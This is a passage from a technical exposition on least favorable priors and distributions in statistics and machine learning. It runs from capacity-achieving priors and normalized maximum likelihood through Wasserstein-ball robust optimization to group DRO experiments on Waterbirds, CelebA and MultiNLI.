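with the divergence in natural logarithms. Each step calculates the Bayes mixture for the current prior, then shifts weight toward the models that it predicts worst. The mirror ascent method for a bounded normal mean follows the same principle.

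For one toss of the two coins, the iteration starts with a weight of 1/2 on each. The mixture gives heads probability 1/4, and the exponential factors are 1.333 for the coin that never lands heads and 1.155 for the fair coin. The fair coin's weight falls to 1.155/(1.155 + 1.333) = 0.464. The next three steps lower it to 0.441, 0.426 and 0.416, and after ten steps it is about 0.401.

The capacity lies between the current mutual information and the current mixture's largest redundancy, so the forecaster can stop when the two are close. In the example, they are 0.311 and 0.415 bits at the start and 0.321 and 0.345 bits after three steps.

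When the parameter is continuous, the algorithm normally needs a grid, which is impractical for a model with many parameters. *Deep Reference Priors* (2022) instead represents the prior with a set of particles to apply the method to neural networks.

### Jeffreys' prior as the limit

For n independent observations from a smooth model with d parameters, the redundancy of a Bayes mixture has a simple approximation when n is large. If the prior has a positive density w(θ), the redundancy at a θ away from the edges of the parameter space is approximately

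(d/2)log(n/(2πe)) + log(√det I(θ) / w(θ)).

I(θ) is the Fisher information matrix of one observation, which measures how quickly the model's distribution changes with θ. The first term is the same for every prior. The second is constant only if w(θ) is proportional to √det I(θ), a choice known as *Jeffreys' prior*. It makes the mixture approximately an equalizer rule, and the capacity is approximately

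(d/2)log(n/(2πe)) + log ∫ √det I(θ) dθ.

Each parameter therefore adds about half a bit of excess loss every time the sample size doubles. Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron proved in 1994 that Jeffreys' prior is asymptotically least favorable. In *High dimensional reference priors*, Clarke and Ghosal trace the underlying result to Ibragimov and Hasminsky in 1973 and credit José Bernardo with recognizing in 1979 that a capacity-achieving prior is useful in Bayesian statistics as a *reference prior*.

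For a coin with unknown probability of heads θ, Jeffreys' prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2), which is densest near 0 and 1. After k heads in t tosses, its mixture predicts heads with probability (k + ½)/(t + 1). Under a uniform prior the prediction is (k + 1)/(t + 2), a rule that goes back to Laplace. Over 100 tosses, the two have these redundancies:

| Prior | Fair coin | Coin that never lands heads |
|---|---|---|
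| Uniform | 2.29 bits | 6.66 bits |
| Jeffreys | 2.93 bits | 4.15 bits |

The asymptotic formula also gives a capacity of 2.93 bits for 100 tosses. At θ = 0, the mixture under Jeffreys' prior has a redundancy about 1.22 bits above this. The gap does not disappear as n grows, so the mixture is not asymptotically minimax. The prior is still asymptotically least favorable, because it gives so little weight to values of θ near 0 and 1, where the approximation fails, that the average redundancy is hardly affected. Merhav and Feder note that a slight modification of the prior makes the mixture asymptotically minimax.

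Under squared error, by contrast, the least favorable prior for the same coin gathers around one half as n grows.

### Discrete priors for finite samples

For any finite number of tosses, the capacity-achieving prior differs considerably from its smooth limit. *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues, 2017) shows that this prior is almost always discrete. For one toss, it puts probability 1/2 on each of θ = 0 and θ = 1, and the capacity is exactly one bit. For two tosses, it puts 15/34 on each of θ = 0 and θ = 1 and 2/17 on θ = 1/2, and the capacity is 1.09 bits.

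The reason is the same as for a bounded normal mean. The redundancy D(p_θ‖m\*) is a nonconstant analytic function of θ, so it can reach its maximum, C, at only finitely many points.

The results of Mattingly and colleagues imply that the number of points in the prior grows roughly as n^(2/3) for n tosses. The spacing between points therefore shrinks faster than the standard error of an estimate of θ, which shrinks as n^(−1/2). Neighboring points eventually become too close for the data to distinguish, and the prior approaches Jeffreys'.

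The optimal prior differs most from Jeffreys' prior when a model has many parameters that the data barely constrain. Mattingly and colleagues describe a model in which the data can determine one parameter, between 0 and 1, and the ranges of the others are proportional to it. With ten other parameters, Jeffreys' prior puts half its weight on values of the first parameter above 0.94, because the others have wider ranges there. The optimal prior avoids this because it is unaffected by differences that the experiment can't detect.

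In another example, an experimenter takes noisy readings at two times from a mixture of two radioactive isotopes with unknown decay rates. If the noise is large, the optimal prior puts weight only on the two extreme cases, in which neither isotope decays or both decay immediately. With less noise, it also puts weight on other points where the two rates are equal, which form a simpler model with one parameter. It includes points with two different, intermediate rates only when the noise is small. Mattingly and colleagues therefore recommend using the prior to choose a model no more complicated than the data can support.

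A discrete prior almost certainly excludes the true parameter value. This does no harm to a minimax forecaster, whose guarantee of at most C holds for every θ, including those with zero weight, but it makes the prior hard to accept as a belief, because no amount of data can persuade a Bayesian of a value with prior probability zero. Collecting more data than planned also requires a new prior, and the resulting change in the posterior does not follow Bayes' theorem. Mattingly and colleagues accept both consequences, arguing that a useful theory leaves out invisible details by design and that the amount of data is part of the description of an experiment.

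### Normalized maximum likelihood

Redundancy is an average over data from a true model. A stricter standard compares the forecast on each individual sequence with the model that fits that sequence best in hindsight. The *regret* on a sequence x is then

log(max_θ p_θ(x) / q(x)),

and the forecaster wants the smallest possible regret on the worst sequence. This standard does not assume that any of the models is true.

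Yuri Shtarkov solved this problem in 1987. Let S be the sum of max_θ p_θ(x) over all sequences. If S is finite, the minimax forecast is

q(x) = max_θ p_θ(x) / S,

known as *normalized maximum likelihood* (NML). Its regret is log S on every sequence. Any other forecast must give some sequence a lower probability than NML does, so its regret on that sequence is higher.

NML is generally not a Bayes mixture. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 1/4 or 3/4, and the forecaster predicts two tosses. The best-fitting model gives two heads and two tails a probability of 9/16 each, and each mixed sequence 3/16, so the four probabilities sum to S = 3/2. NML therefore gives each mixed sequence a probability of 1/8, but under both coins, and hence under every mixture of them, that probability is 3/16.

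| Forecast | Largest regret on a sequence | Redundancy under either coin |
|---|---|---|
| NML | 0.58 bits | 0.39 bits |
| Equal mixture of the coins | 0.85 bits | 0.33 bits |

Each forecast is minimax under its own criterion. NML still has a least favorable distribution if Nature can choose any distribution P over sequences. The best forecast against a known P is P itself, and its expected regret is log S − D(P‖NML), which is largest when P is NML. So NML is a Bayes rule for a distribution over sequences, but no prior over the models produces that distribution.

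Bondaschi and Gastpar describe a family of forecasts that connects the two standards. For a number α ≥ 1 and a prior w, the forecast is proportional to

(Σ w(θ)p_θ(x)^α)^(1/α).

At α = 1, this is the Bayes mixture. As α grows, the best-fitting model dominates the sum, and the forecast approaches NML. Each α has its own regret-capacity theorem, with a different measure of information to maximize.

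For smooth families and long sequences, NML and a Bayes mixture can perform almost equally well. Over 100 tosses of a coin with unknown bias, NML's regret is 3.72 bits on every sequence, while that of the mixture under Jeffreys' prior is at most 4.15 bits. *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (2024) studies mixtures that approach the minimax regret as the sequences grow. *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation* (2014) shows that NML can be written exactly as a weighted sum of models, but some weights may be negative, in which case they don't form a prior.

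*Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) proves that when the comparison set is a larger class and doesn't have to contain the true model, every Bayesian mixture may be suboptimal, even asymptotically.

### Priors for pretraining

The choice of prior has become a practical question in training neural networks for *in-context prediction*, where a network makes predictions from a new sequence or dataset without further training. If developers train the network with log loss on sequences from many sources, the best possible network computes the Bayes mixture under the distribution of those sources. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) uses this Bayesian predictor as the target for transformers, the type of network used in current language models. For a smooth family with k parameters, the target's cumulative regret after t symbols is about (k/2)log₂ t bits.

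The theory supports training on a capacity-achieving prior. *The LZ78 Source* (2025) gives some indirect evidence for this. It compares transformers trained on sequences from a random source based on the LZ78 compression algorithm, with either Jeffreys' prior or a Dirichlet(2, 2) prior, which favors probabilities near one half. Transformers with more than one layer that were trained with Jeffreys' prior predicted better as they read further into a sequence, including on human DNA. Transformers trained with the other prior improved less. The comparison does not show that Jeffreys' prior is least favorable for this source, and sequences from the other prior may simply contain less structure to learn.

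*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that priors with heavier tails help when the test task is far from most training tasks. In one example, N training tasks are drawn from a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, and the leading error term for a distant task θ\* scales as |θ\*|^(2ν+2)/N². Lowering ν makes the tails heavier. For θ\* = 10, lowering it from 3 to 1 reduces |θ\*|^(2ν+2) by a factor of 10,000.

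Ma and Wang (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove that a transformer pretrained on a mixture of tasks of different difficulty achieves the optimal rate of convergence for the difficulty of a new task. This holds uniformly over all test distributions within a certain distance of the training distribution for that difficulty. Even an estimator with access to the test distribution could not achieve a faster rate. The guarantee covers only rates, so constant factors may still depend on the prior.

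A more direct approach adjusts the prior during training. TabPFN V2, a network trained on synthetic datasets, classifies rows of a table using labeled examples supplied as input. In *Robust Tabular Foundation Models*, Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2025) continued its training while an adversary changed the data generator to produce datasets on which the network did badly. They report that this raised mean normalized AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, by up to 6%.

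*RAD-TFM* (2026) extends the method by requiring the adversary to generate realistic data, much as a Gamma-minimax problem limits Nature to plausible priors. The adversary seeks datasets with a large "optimality gap" instead of a large loss. As with redundancy, this keeps it from choosing datasets that are too noisy for any method to predict. The largest reported gain across six benchmarks is 10.8 percentage points over the strongest baseline, with fewer than 100,000 additional synthetic datasets. The gains don't show that the adversary reached a least favorable prior.

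The best prior also depends on what the learner sees before the test. Bondaschi and Gastpar consider a forecaster who observes n training sequences from an unknown coin, then predicts one more. The minimax redundancy equals the largest *conditional* mutual information, which is the information the new sequence adds about the coin beyond the training data. For long sequences and coins that are not too close to 0 or 1, forecasters who add a constant between ½ and 1 to each count have a redundancy of about ½log₂(1 + 1/n). This is half a bit after one training sequence and 0.007 bits after 100. *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (Bondaschi and Gastpar, 2026) shows that the best constant over all coins changes with n. Each constant corresponds to a different Beta prior, so a forecaster who expects more training data should start from a different prior.

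## Balls around the training data: when a least favorable distribution exists

A forecaster who mixes models must choose the family of models in advance. A learner with training data can instead build the ambiguity set from the data by allowing every distribution close enough to a *reference distribution*. The reference is usually the *empirical distribution*, which gives each of the n training examples probability 1/n.

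Early work on DRO used sets of distributions with known moments. In 1958, for example, Herbert Scarf studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets always include distributions that a large sample would rule out. With a ball around the reference distribution, the learner can shrink the radius as data accumulate, and at radius zero DRO is the same as ERM.

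### Moving examples or reweighting them

One way to measure closeness is *optimal transport*, the lowest average cost of moving probability from one distribution to the other. If the cost of a move is the pth power of its distance, the pth root of the lowest average cost is the *Wasserstein-p distance*. A Wasserstein-1 ball therefore limits the average distance that Nature can move the data, and a Wasserstein-2 ball limits the root mean square distance.

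The other way to define the ball is with an f-divergence, an average of a convex function of the likelihood ratio, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. These balls exclude any distribution that gives probability to points where the reference has none, so when the ball is centered on a sample, Nature can only reweight the examples.

On a finite sample, the permitted weights form a closed, bounded and convex set. So if the loss is finite and convex in the model's parameters, and the set of allowed parameters is convex, the minimax and maximin values agree and some choice of weights is least favorable. Transport balls require more conditions because Nature can move examples to new points, including very distant ones.

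### What each condition guarantees

*New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2023) proves a minimax theorem for transport balls. The theorem assumes that the model's parameters form a convex set and that the loss is convex in them. The ball is always convex, and the expected loss is linear in the distribution. The remaining conditions fall into two groups, one for each player.

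- **Learner's side.** The loss must not jump up at a limit of the parameters, and some model must have a finite worst-case loss. Under some distribution in the ball, the models with expected loss below any given level must form a compact set, as they do if the expected loss grows without bound for extreme parameters. (Losses that can be negative must also satisfy an integrability condition.) The two values are then equal and a robust model exists.
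- **Nature's side.** The transport cost must be at least the pth power of a distance, and the reference must have a finite average cost of transport to some fixed point. The loss must not drop at a limit of the data, and it must grow more slowly than the pth power of the distance. Some distribution in the ball must also have a Bayes risk above minus infinity. The two values are then equal and a least favorable distribution exists. (This part also has a technical continuity condition on the cost.)

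Either group is enough for equal values, but a saddle point requires both a robust model and a least favorable distribution.

The growth condition prevents Nature from gaining by sending a little probability very far away. In a Wasserstein-p ball of radius ρ, Nature can move at most a fraction ρ^p/K^p of the probability a distance of K or more. If the loss grows like the rth power of the distance, moving that fraction adds roughly K^r·ρ^p/K^p to the expected loss. This shrinks to zero as K grows if r is less than p, but not if r equals p.

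### Probability that escapes to infinity

Suppose every training example is 0, and the learner predicts a constant under Huber's loss with k = 1. The loss for an error t is t²/2 if |t| ≤ 1, and |t| − 1/2 otherwise. The ambiguity set is a Wasserstein-1 ball of radius 0.5 around the training data.

For any n ≥ 2, Nature can move a share 1/n of the probability a distance n/2, half of it in each direction. By symmetry, the learner's best reply is still to predict 0, with an expected loss of

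(1/n)(n/2 − 1/2) = 0.5 − 1/(2n).

This approaches 0.5 as n grows but never reaches it. No other distribution in the ball reaches it either, because the loss from any nonzero error is less than the error's size, and the average size is at most 0.5. Both values of the game are 0.5 and predicting 0 is robust, but there is no least favorable distribution. Nature's distributions converge to the reference, which has a Bayes risk of 0.

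Bounding the data ensures that a least favorable distribution exists. If the data must lie between −10 and 10, this distribution puts 2.5% of the probability at each end, for a Bayes risk of 0.475. A Wasserstein-2 ball of the same radius also works, because it penalizes long moves more heavily. The least favorable distribution then has half of the examples at −0.5 and half at 0.5, for a Bayes risk of 0.125.

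### Stretching the sample

Suppose the learner predicts a constant θ under squared error. The reference distribution has mean μ and standard deviation 1, and the ambiguity set is a Wasserstein-2 ball of radius 0.5. Because the loss grows at the same rate as the transport cost, the theorem guarantees that the minimax and maximin values are equal and that a robust prediction exists. It doesn't guarantee a least favorable distribution, but we can find one directly.

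Let Ẑ follow the reference and let Z be its value after Nature's move. The root mean square obeys the triangle inequality, so

√E[(Z − θ)²] ≤ √E[(Ẑ − θ)²] + √E[(Z − Ẑ)²] ≤ √(1 + (μ − θ)²) + 0.5.

For θ = μ, the right side is 1.5, so predicting the mean never has an expected loss above 1.5² = 2.25.

Nature can force this loss by stretching the data about their mean, replacing each value ẑ with μ + 1.5(ẑ − μ). Each example moves by 0.5(ẑ − μ), and the root mean square of these moves is 0.5, so the stretched distribution is in the ball. Its mean is still μ and its variance is 2.25. The Bayes risk under squared error is the variance, so no prediction has an expected loss below 2.25 under this distribution. The stretched distribution is therefore least favorable and forms a saddle point with the prediction μ.

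The robust prediction is the same as the ordinary one, and only the guaranteed loss differs. A divergence ball may not change the guaranteed loss either. If the training examples are half −1 and half 1, predicting 0 has a loss of 1 on every example, so reweighting the examples can't raise the average loss.

Robust training does change the model in regression, where Nature can move the features as well as the labels. Suppose a feature x and a label y both have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation 0.8, and the learner predicts βx. According to a formula that Shafiee and colleagues derive, and that earlier work on robust least squares first found, the square root of the worst-case loss is

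√(1 − 1.6β + β²) + 0.5√(1 + β²).

The first term is the ordinary root mean square error, which is smallest at β = 0.8. The second penalizes steep slopes, which lowers the robust slope to about 0.63. The least favorable distribution moves each example directly away from the line with this slope, in proportion to the example's distance from the line. Ordinary least squares on the moved data also gives a slope of 0.63.

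### Worst for one model or for all of them

For a fixed model, the expected loss is linear in the distribution. Shafiee and colleagues find the largest expected loss over the ball by solving a dual problem with one extra variable, a penalty per unit of transport. Each training example moves to the point where the loss minus the penalty for the move is highest, and the penalty is just large enough to keep the total transport within the budget.

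A least favorable distribution instead maximizes the Bayes risk, which is a concave function of the distribution. This is considerably harder because the learner's best response changes with the distribution. If the data are a finite sample and the loss is a maximum of finitely many functions, each convex in the parameters and concave in the data, both problems reduce to finite convex programs under some further conditions.

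In the constant-prediction example, suppose the learner predicts μ + 1. The worst-case distribution for this prediction stretches the data about μ + 1 instead of μ, which moves the mean to about μ − 0.35 and gives a loss of 3.66. A learner who knew this distribution would predict its mean and have a loss of 1.83, which is less than 2.25, the smallest loss any prediction can achieve under the least favorable distribution.

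When a saddle point exists, every least favorable distribution is a worst case for the robust model, but the converse can fail. Suppose a classifier multiplies a feature u by a weight θ, with signs chosen so that a positive product means a correct answer. Its *hinge loss* is max{0, 1 − θu}. Every training example has u = 1, and Nature can move the feature by up to 0.5 on average. The robust weight is θ = 1, with a worst-case loss of 0.5.

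| Distribution of u | Loss at θ = 1 | Lowest loss for any θ |
|---|---|---|
| All examples at 1 (reference) | 0 | 0 |
| All examples at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, at θ = 2 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two distributions are equally bad for θ = 1, but only the last is least favorable. Doubling the weight removes the loss when all the examples are at 0.5, while no weight reduces the loss on examples whose feature is 0.

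Shafiee and colleagues describe the least favorable distributions for support vector machines, a kind of linear classifier, when there are many features. With labels y of −1 and 1, Nature selects part of the training data and moves it until the average of y times the features is zero on that part. The average of 1 − yθ·x on that part is then 1 for every θ. The hinge loss is always at least 1 − yθ·x, so every linear classifier has an average loss of at least 1 on those examples. Nature selects as much of the data as its transport budget allows. There is usually a continuum of ways to divide the movement among the examples, so the least favorable distribution is not unique.

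### An experiment with handwritten digits

Shafiee and colleagues compared the two kinds of distribution by training a robust support vector machine on ten images of handwritten 3s and 8s from the MNIST dataset. Nature could change the brightness of the pixels but not the labels, and the size of a change to an image was measured by the largest change to any pixel. For several radii, they computed a least favorable distribution and a worst-case distribution for the robust classifier, and displayed the altered images.

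In the worst-case distributions, the altered images differed from the originals in a few pixels that looked like noise. Some of the least favorable images looked like the other digit. One 8, for example, appeared to become a 3 at every positive radius. Shafiee and colleagues conclude that the worst-case images can at best deceive an algorithm, whereas the least favorable ones "can even deceive a human". They suggest this is because the least favorable distribution has to fool every possible classifier instead of just one.

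That explanation fits the one-feature example, where the least favorable distribution removes the information that any classifier would need. But the evidence is only ten images that the researchers judged by eye, with no reported test on human subjects, and "every possible classifier" here means every linear one. The comparison also depends on which worst-case distribution the solver returned. The least favorable distributions are themselves worst cases for the robust classifier, so a different solver could have returned the deceptive images in both conditions.

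### When robust training returns the ordinary classifier

Zero-one loss is not convex in a classifier's parameters, so the minimax theorem does not apply. Hu, Niu and colleagues prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) that with this loss and an f-divergence ball, robust training selects the same classifiers as ordinary training.

For any classifier, Nature maximizes the error by increasing the weight of all the misclassified examples by the same factor. The worst-case error therefore depends only on the ordinary error rate and the radius. With a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.1, ordinary error rates of 5%, 10% and 20% become worst-case error rates of about 17%, 26% and 40%. The ranking of the classifiers stays the same unless the radius is so large that some tie at a worst-case error of 100%. Without such ties, the robust classifier is also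 the best available one for the reference distribution, even though the reference is generally not least favorable.

In practice, developers train classifiers with smoother losses, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues show that if the learner knows the reference distribution exactly and can use any function, robust training with many of these losses still has a solution that makes the same predictions as the optimal classifier for the reference. They also show that with a finite sample and a restricted model that outputs a single number, any stationary point of robust training (a point where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers. Robust training can still improve robustness in regression, where the learner is judged by the same loss used in training, but not necessarily in classification. Hu and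 colleagues recommend restricting the possible shifts, for example by letting Nature reweight only whole groups of examples.

A transport ball can change which classifier is best even under zero-one loss, because moving an example across the decision boundary uses more of the ball's radius the further the example is from the boundary. Two classifiers with the same error rate can therefore have different worst-case errors. For linear classifiers and a Wasserstein-1 ball, Shafiee and colleagues derive an equivalent training problem that penalizes large weights and assigns partial loss to correctly classified examples near the boundary.

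### Saddle points in estimation and control

When the reference is Gaussian, the least favorable distribution is often Gaussian too. Shafiee and colleagues cite such results for estimation under squared error and for Kalman filtering, which tracks a changing state from noisy measurements. These results hold for both Wasserstein-2 and Kullback–Leibler balls.

A saddle point may not exist if two sources of uncertainty must be independent. *Exactly or Approximately Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation* (Ding, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies how to estimate x from a measurement y = Hx + w, where H is a known matrix and w is noise. The variables x and w are independent, and their distributions lie in separate Wasserstein-2 balls around Gaussian references. Mixing two permitted joint distributions can make x and w dependent, so the ambiguity set is not convex. Ding and colleagues give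 an example with no saddle point, but also derive a condition under which one exists whenever the radii are small enough.

A simple case shows why the radius matters. Let y = x + w, where the reference distributions of x and w both have mean 0 and variance 1, and the ball around each has radius ρ. If Nature moves first, its best move is to raise both standard deviations to 1 + ρ. The learner then estimates x by y/2, with an expected loss of (1 + ρ)²/2.

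The error of this estimator is (x − w)/2, so Nature could also raise the loss by shifting the means of x and w in opposite directions. For ρ up to 1, stretching only the standard deviations is still Nature's best reply, so the pair is a saddle point. For ρ = 2, this gives a loss of 4.5, but Nature can raise the loss to 5 by stretching the standard deviations only to 2 and shifting the means to √3 and −√3. No other estimator can form a saddle point, because y/2 is the only Bayes rule for Nature's best choice when it moves first.

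Nature can't use these shifts when it moves first, because a learner who knew the means would correct for them. It also can't hide their direction by randomizing between the two opposite pairs of shifts, since x and w would then be dependent. When there is no saddle point, Ding and colleagues compute the best linear estimator instead, and its worst-case loss is an upper bound on the minimax value.

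In this example, fixing both means at zero would restore the saddle point at every radius. Fochesato, Falconi and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust LQG with Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity Sets*, also require independent noise but fix its means at zero. They study linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, in which a controller steers a linear system using noisy measurements and tries to minimize a quadratic cost. They restrict the distributions of the initial state and of the noise at each step to separate Kullback–Leibler balls. They prove that a saddle point exists with a linear control policy and Gaussian noise, as in the standard problem. Their algorithm alternates between the two players' regularized best replies, each given by an explicit formula, and provably converges to the set of saddle points.

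## Worst-group training as ordinary training on a reweighted mixture

A ball around the training data lets Nature reweight or move individual examples. Developers often worry about a more specific change, such as a shift in the proportions of patients from different hospitals. *Group DRO* lets Nature choose only the proportions of a fixed list of groups, a restriction Hu and colleagues recommended.

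Let P₁, …, P_m be the distributions of m groups. The ambiguity set contains every mixture Σ q_g P_g whose weights q_g are nonnegative and sum to one. If R_g(θ) is the risk of a model θ on group g, then its risk on a mixture is the weighted average Σ q_g R_g(θ), which is never larger than the highest group risk. The worst-case mixture for a fixed model therefore has all its weight on the group with the highest risk, so group DRO picks the model whose highest group risk is lowest.

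### One mixture that gives the robust model

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues prove in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) that the robust model also minimizes the average loss on one fixed mixture of the groups. They assume the loss is continuous and convex in the model's parameters, and the allowed parameters form a convex, compact set.

The proof applies the general minimax argument. The average loss Σ q_g R_g(θ) is convex in θ and linear in the weights, and the weights form a compact simplex. The minimax and maximin values therefore agree, a robust model exists, and some weights are least favorable. The robust model is then a Bayes rule for the least favorable mixture, so ERM with the right group weights can find it. Those weights are positive only for groups where the robust model has its largest risk. Without convexity, there may be no weights for which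 the robust model minimizes the average loss.

### Two groups and one prediction

Suppose a learner predicts a single number under squared error. Outcomes in the first group have mean 0 and variance 1, and outcomes in the second have mean 2 and variance 3. A prediction c has risk 1 + c² on the first group and 3 + (2 − c)² on the second. If the second group has weight q, the best prediction is the mixture's mean, 2q, and the Bayes risk is the mixture's variance, 1 + 6q − 4q².

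| Weight on the second group | Best prediction | Risk on the first group | Risk on the second group | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 6.24 | 1.56 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The Bayes risk peaks at q = 0.75, where both groups have a risk of 3.25. The least favorable mixture therefore gives the second group 75% of the weight, and the robust prediction is 1.5. If the second group made up a tenth of the training data, ordinary training would leave it with a risk of 6.24. Weighting the groups equally lowers the largest risk to 4, but the second group needs more than equal weight because its outcomes are harder to predict.

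If the second group's variance is 6, the Bayes risk becomes 1 + 9q − 4q², which increases up to q = 1. The second group then gets all the weight, and the robust prediction is 2, with a risk of 5 for the first group and 6 for the second. A prediction of 2.25 would equalize the risks at about 6.06, which is worse for both groups. In this problem, the noisier group gets all the weight whenever the variances differ by more than 4, the squared distance between the means.

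### Finding the weights during training

The proof guarantees that suitable weights exist without giving a formula for them. Sagawa and colleagues find the weights and the model together. Each step of their algorithm draws a group at random and an example from that group, then makes two updates:

- It multiplies the group's weight by e^(ηℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the example and η is a step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to one.
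- It moves the model's parameters down the gradient of the loss, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

The first update is *exponentiated gradient ascent*, which shifts weight toward groups with high loss, much as the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm shifts it toward models that the current mixture predicts badly. A simplified version for the two-group example uses the exact risks and refits the prediction after every update. If we start from equal weights with η = 0.25, the second group's weight rises to 0.62, 0.68 and 0.71 in the first three steps and converges to 0.75.

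For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove a guarantee for the average of the parameters over T steps. The largest group risk of this averaged model exceeds the minimum by an expected amount of at most

2m√(10(B_Θ²B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m)/T),

where B_Θ, B_∇ and B_ℓ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradient and the loss. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps, and the bound grows slightly faster than the number of groups. Neural networks have nonconvex losses, so the guarantee does not cover them, but the algorithm still runs on them and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

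### Sagawa's experiments

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues tested the algorithm on three datasets in which an irrelevant feature correlates with the label. Each group combines one label with one value of that feature. In Waterbirds, made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the label is hair color, and 1,387 of the 162,770 images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the label is whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" often accompany contradictions.

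They compared group DRO with ERM and with *upweighting*, which samples every group equally often. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in parentheses.

| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

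On the two image datasets, equal weights achieved most of the improvement over ERM. On MultiNLI, they did slightly worse than ERM, apparently because they overemphasized a rare group. This fits the two-group example, where the right weights depend on how hard each group is as well as its size.

These results relied on group labels for tuning as well as training, since Sagawa and colleagues chose each model's settings by its accuracy on the worst validation group. For Waterbirds, they also balanced the backgrounds in the validation set, which developers usually can't do. Group DRO still helped when the groups were only approximate. In a separate CelebA test, they replaced sex with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, making 64 groups. Group DRO trained on these groups reached 78.9% worst-group accuracy on the original four, compared with 86.7% when trained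 on the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

### When a network fits every training example

The advantage over ERM mostly disappeared when Sagawa and colleagues trained the networks to convergence with standard settings. Both methods then classified nearly every training example correctly, including those in the rarest groups. Stopping training early restored the advantage. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

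| Dataset | ERM, to convergence | Group DRO, to convergence | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

If some model has zero loss on every training example, it minimizes the average loss on every mixture of the training groups. The Bayes risk is then zero for all weights, so every mixture is least favorable, and every model that fits the data perfectly minimizes the worst-group training loss. The duality still holds, but it no longer helps the learner choose among these models, which may differ greatly on new data. Their errors on rare groups come from poor generalization, which the training objective doesn't measure.

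Which perfect fit the learner reaches depends on the training algorithm. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that the group weights often don't affect which one it reaches. Suppose a linear model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training examples. The first has features (1, 0, 0) and label 1, and the second has features (0, 1, 1) and label 2. Under squared error, each gradient step adds multiples of the examples' features to the parameters, so the second and third parameters always stay equal. The only perfect fit of this form is (1, 1, 1), so training from zero can't reach others such as (1, 2, 0). Changing the examples' weights changes only how quickly the model fits each example.

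The same argument works for any linear model with linearly independent examples, even if the weights change during training. Zhai and colleagues illustrate it with six images of handwritten digits, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO all converged to the same linear model. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks, provided each example's weight settles at a positive value. For linear classifiers under logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the classifier with the widest margin between the classes, whatever the weights are.

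A small penalty on large parameters has little effect on this. For wide networks under squared error, Zhai and colleagues show that if the training loss still falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most order √ε. To make a larger difference, the penalty has to be strong enough to prevent a close fit. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with a strong penalty, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, compared with 21.3% and 37.8% for ERM.

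The theory assumes a linear model or a very wide network and unlimited training time, so it doesn't rule out results like the one on Waterbirds, where group DRO kept a 17-point lead after both methods had fitted the training data. The theory also doesn't cover early stopping, although Zhai and colleagues cite two broad benchmark studies in which robust methods did not significantly improve on ERM even with early stopping. One remedy they discuss is to replace logistic loss, which falls exponentially as confidence in the correct answer grows, with a loss that falls only polynomially, so that the final linear classifier depends on the weights again.

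### Deciding which losses to compare

Group DRO treats a given loss as equally bad in every group. In the two-group example with a variance of 6, this means predicting 2 instead of 1, which lowers the second group's risk from 7 to 6 but raises the first group's from 2 to 5. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, warn that a group with poor data, such as images from bad cameras, can dominate training in this way. The model then improves little on that group and may perform almost as badly on all the others.

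They therefore subtract a *calibration constant* r_g from each group's risk and minimize the largest value of R_g(θ) − r_g. A natural choice for r_g is the lowest risk that a model trained for group g alone can reach. In the example, these constants are the variances, and subtracting them leaves c² and (2 − c)². The robust prediction is then c = 1, and the groups get equal weights, whatever the variances are.

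Słowik and Bottou prove three theorems relating calibration constants to mixture weights. None of the theorems requires convex losses. The first applies to finitely many groups with differentiable risks. If a model is a local minimum of the robust problem, with or without calibration, then the risk on some mixture of the groups has zero gradient at that model.

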